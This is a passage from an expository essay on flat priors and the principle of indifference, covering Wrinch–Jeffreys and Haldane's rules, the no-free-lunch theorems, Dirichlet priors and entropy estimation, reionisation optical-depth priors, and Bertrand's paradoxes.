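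Zabell gives a simpler diagnosis, that the law remains improbable only because the reasoner started out treating it as extremely improbable. A prior that is flat over the possible numbers of black ravens gives the law a probability of about one in a million, and 5,000 observations multiply this by about 5,000. When the population is infinite, the reasoner starts out certain that the law is false. According to *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, the principle of indifference therefore amounts to denying general laws without evidence.

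In 1919, within a year of Broad's paper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a remedy that gave the law a separate lump of prior probability and spread only the remainder over the other possibilities. Suppose the law gets 1/2 and the other 1/2 is flat over all proportions. A run of m black ravens is certain if the law is true and has probability 1/(m + 1) if it is false. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the law by m + 1, which raises its probability to (m + 1)/(m + 2). After 5,000 black ravens, that is 99.98%. A sceptic who initially gave the law one chance in a thousand would now give it 83%, though a single white raven would reduce both figures to zero.

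In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out what this kind of prior implies for the next case. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, who correct a slip in his formula, the probability of an exception after m confirming cases is 1/(m + 2)², compared with 1/(m + 2) under Laplace's rule. After 100 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives one chance in 102 that the next won't be black, and Haldane's gives one in 10,404. The two probabilities differ more over long runs. After ten confirming cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next eleven will all conform, while Haldane's gives 23/24. Jeffreys published a similar rule for finite populations a year later.

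For the plant, the remedy is to combine two of the flat priors. With two possible causes, a reasoner might put 1/2 on a single common cause, split evenly between hardware and software, and 1/2 on a flat prior over spectra. If all ten failures turn out to be hardware, the reasoner compares how probable that result was under each hypothesis. The hypothesis that every failure is hardware started at 1/4, and under it the result was certain. The flat prior over spectra started at 1/2, and under it the result had a probability of 1/11. The posterior probability of a common cause is therefore 11/13, or about 85%. If one of the ten had been software, that would have ruled out a common cause, and the reasoner would have continued with Laplace's rule.

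There are countless possible laws, though, and they can't all have large lumps of probability. Wrinch and Jeffreys's approach therefore requires a way to decide which laws get one. One proposal is to give more probability to simpler laws.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s a version of Boole's result reappeared in machine learning. A learning algorithm takes correctly labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. The target function gives the correct label for every possible input. David Wolpert proved that if we average uniformly over all target functions, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training examples. People call this and related results the no-free-lunch theorems.

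A target function is like a complete record, but it covers inputs instead of failures, so a uniform average over functions is a flat prior over complete records. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Three mornings have eight possible histories. A prediction rule specifies a guess for each of seven situations: before any data, after each of the two possible first days, and after each of the four possible first pairs of days. This gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history, so all 128 have an average error rate of 1/2.

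Whatever has happened so far, half of the histories that fit it continue with a tasty bowl and half with a bad one, so any guess about the next bowl is wrong in half of them. Predicting that each day will be like the one before therefore works no better than predicting the opposite.

This changes if we weight the same eight histories by m*. The two histories in which every bowl is the same get 1/4 each, and the other six get 1/12 each. Predicting that each day will be like the one before is then wrong 39% of the time, and the opposite rule is wrong 61% of the time. Both figures include the first morning, when there is no previous day to use.

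The theorem concerns only inputs that the algorithm has not seen, because on the others it could repeat the labels it was given. Another version allows labels to be partly random. Each kind of bowl, such as hot, bright and odourless, has its own unknown chance of being tasty. With a flat prior over these chances, the expected error on a kind of bowl that nobody has tried is still 1/2. Eating many hot, bright, odourless bowls teaches the person only about bowls of that kind. A flat prior over shares allows learning in Laplace's case because he assumed that all the cases have the same unknown chance.

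In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies the theorem to cross-validation, a common way of choosing between algorithms by testing each one on data held back from its training and keeping the most accurate. He compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the *least* accurate. Both scientists follow a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, so both procedures count as learning algorithms and the theorem applies to them. Averaged over all target functions, the second scientist does as well as the first.

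### What the theorem does not show

Wolpert uses a uniform distribution over target functions as a tool for comparing algorithms. He writes that nobody should read the theorem as advocating that distribution, and the theorem doesn't show that all target functions are equally probable. He thinks its main lesson is that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is making an assumption about which functions are likely to arise. Pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't justify the preference, because the departure from uniformity has to favour the preferred algorithm. If tasty and bad bowls always alternated, the world would be highly regular, but the rule that expects each day to be like the last would be wrong every morning after the first.

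In the 1990s Wolpert also made a stronger claim, that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this depends on assuming a uniform distribution, which he never justified. They cite R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that the uniform distribution defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so all algorithms do equally badly there. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that someone with a flat prior over complete records of an endless series is certain that no computer program could generate the series.

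Wolpert replied that although a critic might propose a non-uniform prior that favours algorithm A, just as many priors favour algorithm B, so the uniform prior represents the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting priors in this way treats them all as equally important, which needs justification just as much as treating all functions as equally probable did. I find their answer convincing.

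 A flat prior over priors is one more flat prior.

A weaker conclusion holds even without assuming uniformity. Every algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes from this that learning is possible only if one excludes some cases in advance. Carnap had similarly noticed in 1950 that, for any two inductive methods, the first does better than the second in some state-descriptions.

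Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this undermines ordinary machine learning. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that represents the user's assumptions. We can often use learning theory to prove that such an algorithm does as well as possible given the model. Laplace's rule, for example, gives the right predictions for someone who accepts a flat prior over shares, but that doesn't justify accepting the prior.

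### Is wanting to learn a good reason?

Carnap rejected m† because a reasoner who adopts it can't learn from experience. But wanting to learn from past cases doesn't make them informative. If a gambler knows that a coin is fair, a flat prior over complete records is right, and ten heads in a row shouldn't change the gambler's expectations. Someone who used Laplace's rule after three heads would put the chance of a fourth at 4/5. They would consider 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and buying it at that price would lose them 30 cents on average.

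Carnap suggested a more modest way to defend an inductive method, by showing that it gives the reasoner a better prospect of reaching their goal. If the cases are unrelated and both outcomes have equal chances, every way of guessing is right half the time, so a reasoner does no worse by going by past frequencies. If one outcome is much more common, that reasoner does much better. This is a good practical argument, but it covers only guesses, not bets, as the coin shows, and it fails in a world where outcomes tend to alternate.

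A better argument against m† is that it requires too much certainty. For a series that could continue indefinitely, using a flat prior over complete records means being certain that the cases are unrelated and that each outcome has an equal chance. Few people are that certain about machine failures, and even a small initial doubt is enough for learning. Suppose an engineer gives 99% probability to the hypothesis of unrelated, equal-chance failures and 1% to a flat prior over spectra, with hardware and software as the only causes. After ten hardware failures in a row, the two are almost equally probable. After twenty, the engineer gives 99.8% to the flat prior over spectra and about 95% to the next failure being hardware.

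This argument rules out m† for anyone with such doubts, but it doesn't single out m*. Every finite value of λ allows learning, and so do the mixtures of Wrinch, Jeffreys and Haldane. De Finetti showed that, for exchangeable cases, reasoners with very different priors over shares will come to expect roughly the frequency they have observed, given enough data. They can still disagree for a long time about how much a few cases show. Speed of learning can't decide between these priors either, because the fastest learner is the reasoner with a flat prior over a single common cause, who becomes certain about every failure at the plant after investigating one.

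## What does a flat prior over spectra assume when there are many categories?

At the plant, a flat prior over spectra gives a probability of 3/4 that one of the three causes (hardware, software or human error) accounts for more than half of failures in the long run. If an engineer listed many more causes, such as 30 types of component or 1,000 individual parts, a flat prior would make such a dominant cause almost impossible.

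Under this prior, the probability that a particular one of K causes has a share greater than x is (1 − x)^(K − 1), because the spectra that meet this condition form a copy of the whole space shrunk by a factor of 1 − x in each of K − 1 directions. At most one cause can have more than half of the total, so the probability that some cause does is K/2^(K − 1). That is 31% for five causes, 2% for ten and one in 18 million for thirty.

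### The largest share

Each cause's share has a mean of 1/K and a standard deviation of 1/K × √((K − 1)/(K + 1)), which is close to the mean when K is large.

We can find the expected largest share by picturing K light bulbs with independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes, each with mean 1. The probability density of any set of lifetimes depends only on their total, so all ways of dividing a given total are equally probable. The bulbs' shares of the total therefore follow the flat prior over spectra.

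An exponential bulb that still works is as good as new. With K bulbs burning, the first lasts 1/K on average. The next failure comes after another 1/(K − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average of 1. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, while the total of all the lifetimes averages K. Since the shares are independent of the total, the expected largest share is

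(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K)/K.

The shortest lifetime averages 1/K, so the expected smallest share is 1/K².

| Number of causes (K) | Average share | Standard deviation | Expected largest share | Expected smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 24% | 61% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 46% | 4% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 13% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.0001% |

Under a flat prior over spectra with 1,000 parts, the probability that at least one part accounts for more than 1% of failures is about 4%. An engineer who suspects that a few bad parts cause most of the trouble shouldn't use this prior.

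### In what sense are these spectra nearly flat?

Loredo and Wolpert drew ten spectra at random from the flat prior with five bins, and ten more with thirty. Some of the five-bin samples were roughly level, and others had one or more large bins. They describe all the thirty-bin samples as nearly flat, and explain that most of the space of possible spectra lies near the middle, where the shares are nearly equal.

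This is true of absolute distances. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between a random spectrum and the even split is 0.37 with five causes, 0.18 with thirty and 0.03 with a thousand, while the distance from the even split to a corner stays close to 1. But the shares are far from equal relative to one another. With thirty causes, the largest share is on average four times the mean, and the smallest is a thirtieth of the mean. Making a spectrum even would require moving an average of 33% of the total between causes when there are five and 37% when there are a thousand, so by this measure spectra become slightly less even as the list gets longer.

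The total for any large group of causes that the reasoner picks in advance does become nearly fixed as the number of causes, K, grows. A group of m causes has an average total of m/K, with a variance of (m/K)(1 − m/K)/(K + 1). For a group containing half the causes, the standard deviation is 29 percentage points with two causes, 9 with thirty and 1.6 with a thousand. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 parts are painted red and the others blue. Before seeing any failures, a reasoner with this prior is 95% sure that red parts will account for between 47% and 53% of them.

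The flat prior also nearly fixes how unequal the shares are, though it gives no indication of which parts will fail most often. With 1,000 parts, the 100 that fail most often will account for about a third of all failures, and the 500 that fail least often for about 15%.

### What the prior implies about entropy

Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. For shares q₁, ..., q_K, it is

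H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + ... + q_K log₂ q_K),

in units called bits. It is zero if one cause is behind everything and log₂ K if all the causes are equally common, which is 9.97 bits for 1,000 causes. A spectrum with entropy H is as varied as one with 2^H equally common causes, so 2^H serves as an effective number of causes.

Nemenman and colleagues found that a Dirichlet prior with a fixed concentration almost completely determines the entropy before any data arrive. For K categories and concentration α, their formula for the average entropy in nats is ψ(Kα + 1) − ψ(α + 1), where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When α = 1, this reduces to 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K. For K = 1,000 the average is 6.49 nats, or 9.36 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

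The variance is (α + 1)/(Kα + 1) × ψ₁(α + 1) − ψ₁(Kα + 1), where ψ₁ is the derivative of ψ. For the flat prior with 1,000 causes, the standard deviation is 0.017 nats, or 0.025 bits. The reasoner is therefore about 95% sure that the effective number of causes is between 634 and 678. The table gives the results for other concentrations.

| Concentration (α), with K = 1,000 | Average entropy (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Effective number of causes at the average |
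|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.44 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.25 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 7.26 | 0.11 | 154 |
| 1 (flat over spectra) | 9.36 | 0.025 | 656 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 0.003 | 952 |

Each of these priors puts most of its probability on a narrow range of entropies. Nemenman and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the entropy is greatest when α is about 1/K, and even then it is only 0.61 bits, although entropy can range over almost ten bits.

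A modest amount of data doesn't correct this. Suppose the first 100 failures all come from the same pump. Most people would decide well before the hundredth failure that the pump is the main problem. With a flat prior over spectra for 1,000 parts, the updating formula gives only a 101/1,100, or 9%, probability that the pump will cause the next failure. The expected entropy falls from 9.36 bits to 8.94, which still corresponds to about 490 equally common causes.

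### A prior that is flat over entropy

Nemenman and colleagues used this defect to build a prior for a reasoner who is unsure about the entropy. Each value of α corresponds to a narrow range of entropies, so spreading belief over many values of α spreads it over many entropies. Their mixture prior weights each α by how quickly the average entropy changes there, which makes intervals of equal width between zero and log₂ K roughly equally probable. The approximation is worst for very small α, where a single value covers a wider range of entropies.

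The data then shift belief towards the values of α that predicted them best, and repeated causes are the main evidence. Thirty failures form 435 pairs. We expect fewer than one of these pairs to share a cause if 1,000 parts are equally likely to fail, but about 22 if only 20 parts ever fail and they do so equally often. We can therefore estimate the entropy roughly from the number of repeats, even when most of the parts have never failed.

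In tests on three spectra with 1,000 categories, each typical of a different α, the error in the estimated entropy fell to about 10% with only 30 samples. Simpler methods, including those with a fixed α, were so far off that their results didn't fit on the same graph until there were over 100 samples. The method did slightly worse on a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Its estimates for that distribution were about two standard deviations from the truth between 100 and 1,000 samples. Estimating the entropy is much easier than estimating the spectrum, because the entropy is a single number, and 30 failures are too few to determine the shares of 1,000 parts.

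The original method needs a known number of categories. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, removed this requirement by using Pitman–Yor processes, a family of priors over infinitely many categories. A second setting controls how slowly the shares of rare categories shrink, which lets these priors match the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* better than the corresponding Dirichlet priors do. Fixed settings again imply a narrow range of entropies, so Archer and colleagues mix over both settings. Their estimate is certain to be finite only if the data contain at least two repeats. They say that without any repeats, no method can give a reasonable answer unless it assumes something about the number of categories.

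Hernández, Roman and Nemenman (2022), in *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation*, found that when data are sparse, both estimators depend almost entirely on the sample size, the entropy of the observed shares, the number of repeats and how the repeats are distributed. Many repeats, or repeats spread over many categories, produce estimates that imply the probabilities of rare categories fall off quickly. A moderate number of repeats concentrated in a few categories produces estimates that imply a long tail. These inferences rest on the prior's assumptions about unseen categories, and no estimator is unbiased for every spectrum when data are this sparse.

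A prior that is flat over entropy isn't neutral about everything else. Archer and colleagues say it is not an "objective" prior. It suits estimating the entropy, but another prior might be better for estimating the shares.

### Merging categories

An engineer could sort the failures of 1,000 parts into fewer bins, and it would be strange if this regrouping changed what the engineer believed. Loredo and Wolpert discuss a requirement called aggregation consistency, which says that a rule for choosing α should give the same prior whether one applies it directly to a short list or applies it to a longer list and then merges bins. They credit the first argument of this kind to Wilfred Perks in 1947.

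Merging bins adds up their imaginary cases. With ten bins that each have a concentration of α, the updating formula gives a probability of (n₁ + n₂ + 2α)/(n + 10α) that the next case falls in either of the first two. Merging the bins in pairs leaves five bins with a concentration of 2α each, and the formula gives the first of these the same probability.

The flat prior fails the test. Merging ten bins with α = 1 in pairs gives five bins with α = 2, and that prior favours an even split. The discrepancy is much larger for the red and blue parts. A flat prior over the two colours gives an 80% probability that one colour will account for more than 60% of failures, but a flat prior over 1,000 parts, merged by colour, gives a probability of less than one in a billion.

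Setting α = C/K, for some constant C, passes the test. The total number of imaginary cases is then C, however many categories there are. Ten bins get C/10 each, and merging them in pairs gives five bins with C/5 each, the same as setting α = C/K with K = 5.

This works only if every new bin combines the same number of old ones, although Loredo and Wolpert say it works for any kind of merging. If an engineer merges two of three bins, the two resulting bins have 2C/3 and C/3 imaginary cases, whereas the rule for two bins gives C/2 to each. The engineer can fix this by dividing C among the bins in proportion to their expected shares, so that a merged bin gets the sum of the old bins' cases. In a histogram, the width of each interval can guide the choice of its expected share. *Random irregular histograms* (Simensen, Christensen and Hjort, 2025) uses intervals of unequal width and lets each one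 have its own Dirichlet parameter, which may depend on how the range is divided. Causes of machine failure have no widths, so an engineer would have to judge their expected shares in some other way.

An aggregation-consistent prior also makes assumptions about the spectrum. With C = 2 and 1,000 parts, α is 0.002 and the average entropy is 2.16 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.56, which corresponds to an effective number of only four or five causes. After 100 failures of the same pump, this prior gives a 98% probability that the pump will cause the next failure, compared with 9% under the flat prior. According to Loredo and Wolpert, the two priors give nearly the same estimates of the whole spectrum once every bin has a few observations. Estimates for one or a few bins can still differ dramatically.

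### Reionisation and the total optical depth

Cosmologists have long argued about a similar problem. The hydrogen in the early universe was neutral until radiation, probably from early stars and galaxies, split its atoms into protons and electrons, a process called reionisation. The free electrons scattered some of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The optical depth, τ, measures the total scattering. A value of 0.09 means that about 9% of the light was scattered on its way to us.

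*The Cosmic Microwave Background and the Ionization History of the Universe* (Lewis, Weller and Battye, 2006) divides the history of reionisation into bins of redshift, which is higher for earlier times, and considers a flat prior from zero to one for the ionised fraction in each bin. Unlike the shares of failures at a plant, these fractions don't have to add up to a fixed total, so each can take any value in that range whatever the others are. τ is a weighted sum of the fractions.

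Flat priors on the bins don't give a flat prior on this sum. Suppose, for simplicity, that N bins have the same maximum contribution to τ. The prior for τ then peaks at half of its maximum and gets narrower, relative to that maximum, as N grows. With one bin, the probability that τ is below a quarter of its maximum is 25%. With three bins it is 7%, and with seven it is 1%. A low total requires every bin to be low, and near zero the density is proportional to τ^(N − 1). Adding bins to allow a wider range of histories therefore also assumes more scattering.

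Strong data would overcome this, but the data at the time were weak. Lewis and colleagues analysed three years of WMAP satellite observations with three bins and then with seven. The seven-bin version seemed to show less ionisation at intermediate redshifts, and they concluded that the results came largely from the prior. They also doubted that many cosmologists believed in a random set of seven fractions, since most would expect the ionisation history to have no more than one peak.

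A decade later, the issue affected a possible discovery. Heinrich, Miranda and Hu (2016), in *Complete reionization constraints from Planck 2015 polarization*, analysed data from the Planck satellite. The usual model assumed that reionisation happened in a single step, which rules out a small amount of early ionisation. They instead started from a baseline history and added adjustable amounts of the five patterns to which the polarisation of the background light is most sensitive. With flat priors on the five amounts, τ was 0.092 ± 0.015, compared with 0.079 ± 0.017 for a single step. Redshifts above 15 contributed 0.033 ± 0.016, about two standard deviations above zero. This hinted at very early sources of ionisation, although they noted that contamination of the data could also explain it.

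Millea and Bouchet (2018), in *Cosmic Microwave Background Constraints in Light of Priors Over Reionization Histories*, calculated that the flat priors on the five amounts implied a τ of roughly 0.20 ± 0.07 before any data, far above either estimate. They removed this preference by giving less weight to the values of τ that the original prior had favoured. They also tightened the limits that exclude physically impossible histories, such as those with a negative ionised fraction. The estimate of τ fell to 0.085 ± 0.018, close to the 0.080 ± 0.017 they found for a single step. When they used a prior that was flat over the early contribution instead of over the total, the evidence for an early contribution fell from 2.1 standard deviations to 1.4.

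Heinrich and colleagues had a serious argument on the other side. Their best five-pattern history fitted the data better than the best single step, by 5.3 in twice the log-likelihood, and a comparison of best fits doesn't depend on a prior. But the five-pattern model has four more adjustable numbers, and extra numbers usually improve the fit even when they only describe noise. Noise alone would produce an improvement this large about a quarter of the time if the data can constrain all four, and about one time in fifty if they can constrain only one. Millea and Bouchet objected that nobody had worked out how many the data effectively constrain, so the significance of the better fit was unknown.

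In *Does Planck 2015 polarization favor high redshift reionization?* (2018), Heinrich and Hu also defended the result by extending the analysis to redshifts of 40 and 50, and the early signal remained. Millea and Bouchet replied that extending the range also raises the amount of early scattering that the prior assumes, so this test couldn't show that the prior was harmless.

When Millea and Bouchet used newer, more precise Planck measurements, the hint of early reionisation disappeared, and the contribution to τ from redshifts above 15 was below 0.015 with 95% confidence. The results still depended somewhat on the prior. In another model they had developed, which draws the history through a few movable points, switching from a flat prior on the points' positions to a flat prior on τ shifted the estimate of τ by 0.4 standard deviations. They saw no strong reason to prefer either prior, and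 treated the difference as part of the uncertainty.

Later analyses of Planck data have made the estimate of the total optical depth, τ, more secure. With a flat prior on τ, *Reconstructing the epoch of reionisation with Planck PR4* (2025) gives 0.0576 ± 0.0060. *Discriminating Planck Reionisation Histories with the kSZ Effect* (2026) reports that a frequentist analysis, which needs no prior, gave 0.0581 with nearly the same uncertainty from the same data. The inferred timing of reionisation still depends heavily on the model, because the data mainly constrain the total. *Tangled τ* (2026) finds that the data still allow a modest early flash of ionisation. Alongside its results, the paper shows the prior on τ implied by its assumptions about the flash.

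## Why does the answer change when the same possibilities are described differently?

Suppose an engineer at the plant finds "human error" too vague and replaces it with three narrower causes: misread displays, skipped steps and badly fitted parts. Hardware and software stay on the list, so there are now five causes, and a flat prior gives each a probability of 1/5 of having caused the first failure. The probability of human error has risen from 1/3 to 3/5, although the engineer has learned nothing about the failure. If the list had eighteen kinds of human error, that probability would be 18/20, or 90%.

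A prior that is flat over one partition of the possibilities is usually not flat over another, so the answer depends on how someone drew up the list. This is called the partition problem, and it also affects beliefs about the long run. For example, splitting human error into three separate causes turns a list of three causes into a list of five. Someone with a flat prior over complete records then goes from being certain that human error will account for a third of failures to being certain that it will account for 60%. Under a flat prior over spectra, the probability that human error accounts for more than half of failures rises from 1/4 to 11/16.

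The engineer could keep the probability of human error at 1/3 by dividing it equally among the three kinds, but then the prior would no longer be flat over the five causes. A colleague who started with the five causes and then merged the three kinds of human error would still give human error a probability of 3/5. The principle of indifference gives no reason to start with one list instead of the other.

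### Contradictions in finite cases

An engineer who sticks to one list has an arbitrary prior but a coherent one. Keynes showed that using several partitions at once produces a contradiction. In his example, which Norton retells, someone wonders about the colour of a book they have never seen. They have no more reason to think it red than not red, so they give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. A cover of a single colour can't be two of these at once, so the probability that it is red, black or blue should be the sum of the three. That sum is 3/2, but no probability can exceed 1. An engineer would make the same mistake by giving hardware a probability of 1/2 because a failure either is or isn't due to hardware, and then doing the same for software and for human error.

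This example is easy to dismiss, because "not red" covers many colours and "red" covers only one. Norton also gives a case in which the two conflicting partitions are equally natural. A diamond-shaped board has 13 squares, arranged in rows of one, three, five, three and one, and its columns have the same lengths. Somebody has chosen one square, and we don't know how. If the five rows are equally probable, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5, because each is alone in its row. Both are in the middle column, which therefore has a probability of at least 2/5. But if the five columns are equally probable, the middle column has a probability of 1/5. A quarter turn of the board swaps the rows and columns, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either partition.

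A flat prior over the 13 squares avoids the contradiction, though it gives the middle row a probability of 5/13 and the top row only 1/13. This works because the squares are the board's smallest parts. Norton points out that colours have no smallest parts, since one can always divide a band of wavelengths into narrower bands.

### The change-of-variables rule

For a continuous quantity, the choice of partition becomes a choice of scale. Joseph Bertrand gave an example, recounted in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017). Someone picks a number at random between 0 and 100. The probability that it is greater than 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500. The square lies between 0 and 10,000, and three quarters of that range is above 2,500, so the probability also seems to be 3/4.

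If the prior is flat over the number, the intervals from 10 to 11 and from 90 to 91 each have probability 1/100. Squaring turns them into the intervals from 100 to 121 and from 8,100 to 8,281. Each still has probability 1/100, because the square falls in one of these intervals exactly when the number falls in the matching original. But the first is now 21 units wide and the second is 181. The same probability is spread much more thinly at the top of the scale, so the density of the square can't be flat.

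The general rule follows in the same way. Let x be the original quantity, with density p(x), and let y = g(x) be the new one, where g either always rises or always falls. A tiny interval of width dx has probability p(x) dx. On the new scale its width is |g′(x)| dx, where g′(x) is the slope of g at that point. Density is probability divided by width, so the density of y is

q(y) = p(x) / |g′(x)|.

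For the square, p(x) is 1/100 and the slope is 2x, so q(y) = 1/(200√y). The density is five times as high at y = 100 as at y = 2,500. If p is flat, q is flat only when the slope of g is the same everywhere, so that its graph is a straight line. Converting centimetres to inches or Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore keeps a flat density flat. Squaring a quantity or taking its reciprocal turns a flat density into a sloping one.

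The two calculations agree when we use the rule. The density 1/(200√y) gives a probability of 1/2 that the square is above 2,500, the same as the probability that the number is above 50. The figure of 3/4 comes from assuming a flat density over the squares instead. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) draws the same distinction in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*: renaming the outcomes changes no probabilities if we also convert the prior, but declaring the new quantity uniform replaces the prior.

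### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's best-known example of the problem is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If that is all we know about the cubes, what is the probability that the next one has a side of at most 1 cm?

Each cube's side can be anything up to 2 cm, and half of that range is at or below 1 cm, so a flat prior over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1 cm. The area of one face can be anything up to 4 cm², and a side of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 cm², so a flat prior over face area gives 1/4. The volume can be anything up to 8 cm³, and the same cubes have a volume of at most 1 cm³, so a flat prior over volume gives 1/8.

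The change-of-variables rule turns all three priors into densities for the side, s, which makes them easier to compare.

| Flat over | Density of the side s | Probability that the side is at most 1 cm | Median side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 cm |
| Face area | s/2 | 1/4 | 1.41 cm |
| Volume | 3s²/8 | 1/8 | 1.59 cm |

A flat prior over a cube's volume gives more probability to longer sides than to shorter ones. The probability density over side length is four times as high at 2 cm as at 1 cm. Someone who holds this prior may still feel neutral, because it gives equal probability to any two ranges of volume of the same width.

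More generally, a prior that is flat over the kth power of the side gives a probability of 1/2^k. Since k can be any positive number, the answer can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Most powers would be odd ways to describe a cube, but side, area and volume are all ordinary ones. Someone who paints the cubes might think in terms of area, and someone who buys the metal might use volume.

### Wine and water

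Norton credits the mathematician Richard von Mises with an example that can't be settled by arguing that one quantity is more basic than the other, as one might argue that length is more basic than volume in the cube case. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water?

The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, a range of width 8/3. The part of this range up to 2 has width 5/3, so a flat prior over the ratio gives a probability of 5/8 that there is at most twice as much wine as water. The ratio of water to wine also runs from 1/3 to 3, and it is at least 1/2 when there is at most twice as much wine as water. That part of the range has width 5/2, so a flat prior over this second ratio gives the same event a probability of 15/16.

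The two ratios have the same range, and swapping "wine" and "water" turns one into the other, but neither flat prior treats the two liquids alike. Under a flat prior over wine to water, the probability that the glass holds more wine than water is 3/4. Under a flat prior over water to wine, it is 1/4. A reasoner with no reason to favour either liquid could object to both priors and instead use a flat prior over wine's fraction of the whole mixture, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of more wine than water is then 1/2, and the answer to the original question is 5/6. But other scales also treat the liquids alike. A flat prior over the logarithm of the ratio answers the original question with about 82%, slightly less than 5/6.

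Taking reciprocals causes the same problem with less artificial quantities. In Norton's example of visible light, the bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but in frequency the first covers 150 terahertz and the second only about 70. Similarly, suppose a pump at the plant fails between one and four times a year on average, so that the average time between failures is between three and twelve months. Reliability engineers use both quantities. A flat prior over the failure rate gives a probability of 2/3 that the rate is more than two a year. This is the same as saying that the average time between failures is under six months, but a flat prior over that time gives it a probability of only 1/3.

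### Bertrand's chord

In his most famous example, from 1888, Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. He asked how likely a randomly chosen chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

Take a circle with radius 1. Bertrand derived three answers, each by holding something different uniform.

**The endpoints.** Fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one corner is at that end. The three corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when its other end lies on the arc opposite the fixed corner. If the other end is uniform along the circumference, the probability of this is 1/3. By symmetry, the position of the fixed end doesn't matter.

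A chord with a fixed direction can be described by its distance from the centre, measured along the radius that meets it at a right angle. The closer the chord is to the centre, the longer it is. Each side of the triangle lies halfway along such a radius, at a distance of 1/2, so the chord is longer than a side if its distance is less than 1/2. If the distance is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1/2.

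A chord's midpoint determines the chord, unless the chord is a diameter. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if its midpoint lies within a concentric circle of half the radius. This inner circle has a quarter of the full circle's area, so if the midpoint is uniformly distributed over the area, the probability is 1/4.

The length of a chord depends only on its distance from the centre, d, so all three methods amount to priors over d. In the midpoint method, the probability that the midpoint is within a distance d of the centre is d², so the density is 2d. In the endpoint method, the angle between the chord and the radius at its fixed end is uniform between 0 and 90 degrees, and d is the sine of that angle. Changing variables then gives a density of 2/(π√(1 − d²)).

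| Held uniform | Density of the distance d | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|
| Second endpoint, along the circumference | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint, over the area of the circle | 2d | 1/4 |

The distance method is flat over a length and the midpoint method is flat over an area, so they differ in the same way as side length and face area do in the cube factory.

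Bertrand thought that "none of the three is wrong, none is correct", and that the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require that turning the circle leave the probabilities unchanged, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1, not just Bertrand's three, meets this requirement. Turning the circle constrains the chord's direction but not its distance from the centre, so any prior over the distance is allowed.

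Some people have defended a single answer. Jaynes (1973) argued from symmetry that the problem is well posed and that its unique solution is 1/2. The philosopher Franz Brentano preferred 1/4. In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, Shackel (2024) reports that Brentano argued in an unpublished 1917 manuscript that every point inside the circle, apart from the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so the set of chords can be treated as the set of points. Shackel thinks the midpoint method is ruled out because it gives the infinitely many diameters a probability of zero, since they all share one midpoint and a single point has no area.

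This objection would also count against the other two methods, which give the diameters a probability of zero too. One produces a diameter only when the chord's distance from the centre is exactly zero, and the other only when the second endpoint is exactly opposite the first. A better reply to Brentano is that a one-to-one match between chords and points doesn't determine how probable any set of chords is. In the cube factory, every side length matches exactly one volume, yet a flat prior over side length and a flat prior over volume give different probabilities.

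### Is the question incomplete?

One explanation, which the philosopher Louis Marinoff argued for in 1994, is that Bertrand's three answers are correct replies to three different questions, because "at random" doesn't specify a procedure for producing the chord. Marinoff distinguished seven procedures and allowed that there might be infinitely many. Sassoli de Bianchi describes physical versions of the original three. Tossing two pebbles independently onto the circumference gives 1/3, throwing a long stick across the circle gives 1/2, and tossing one pebble into the circle to mark the midpoint gives 1/4.

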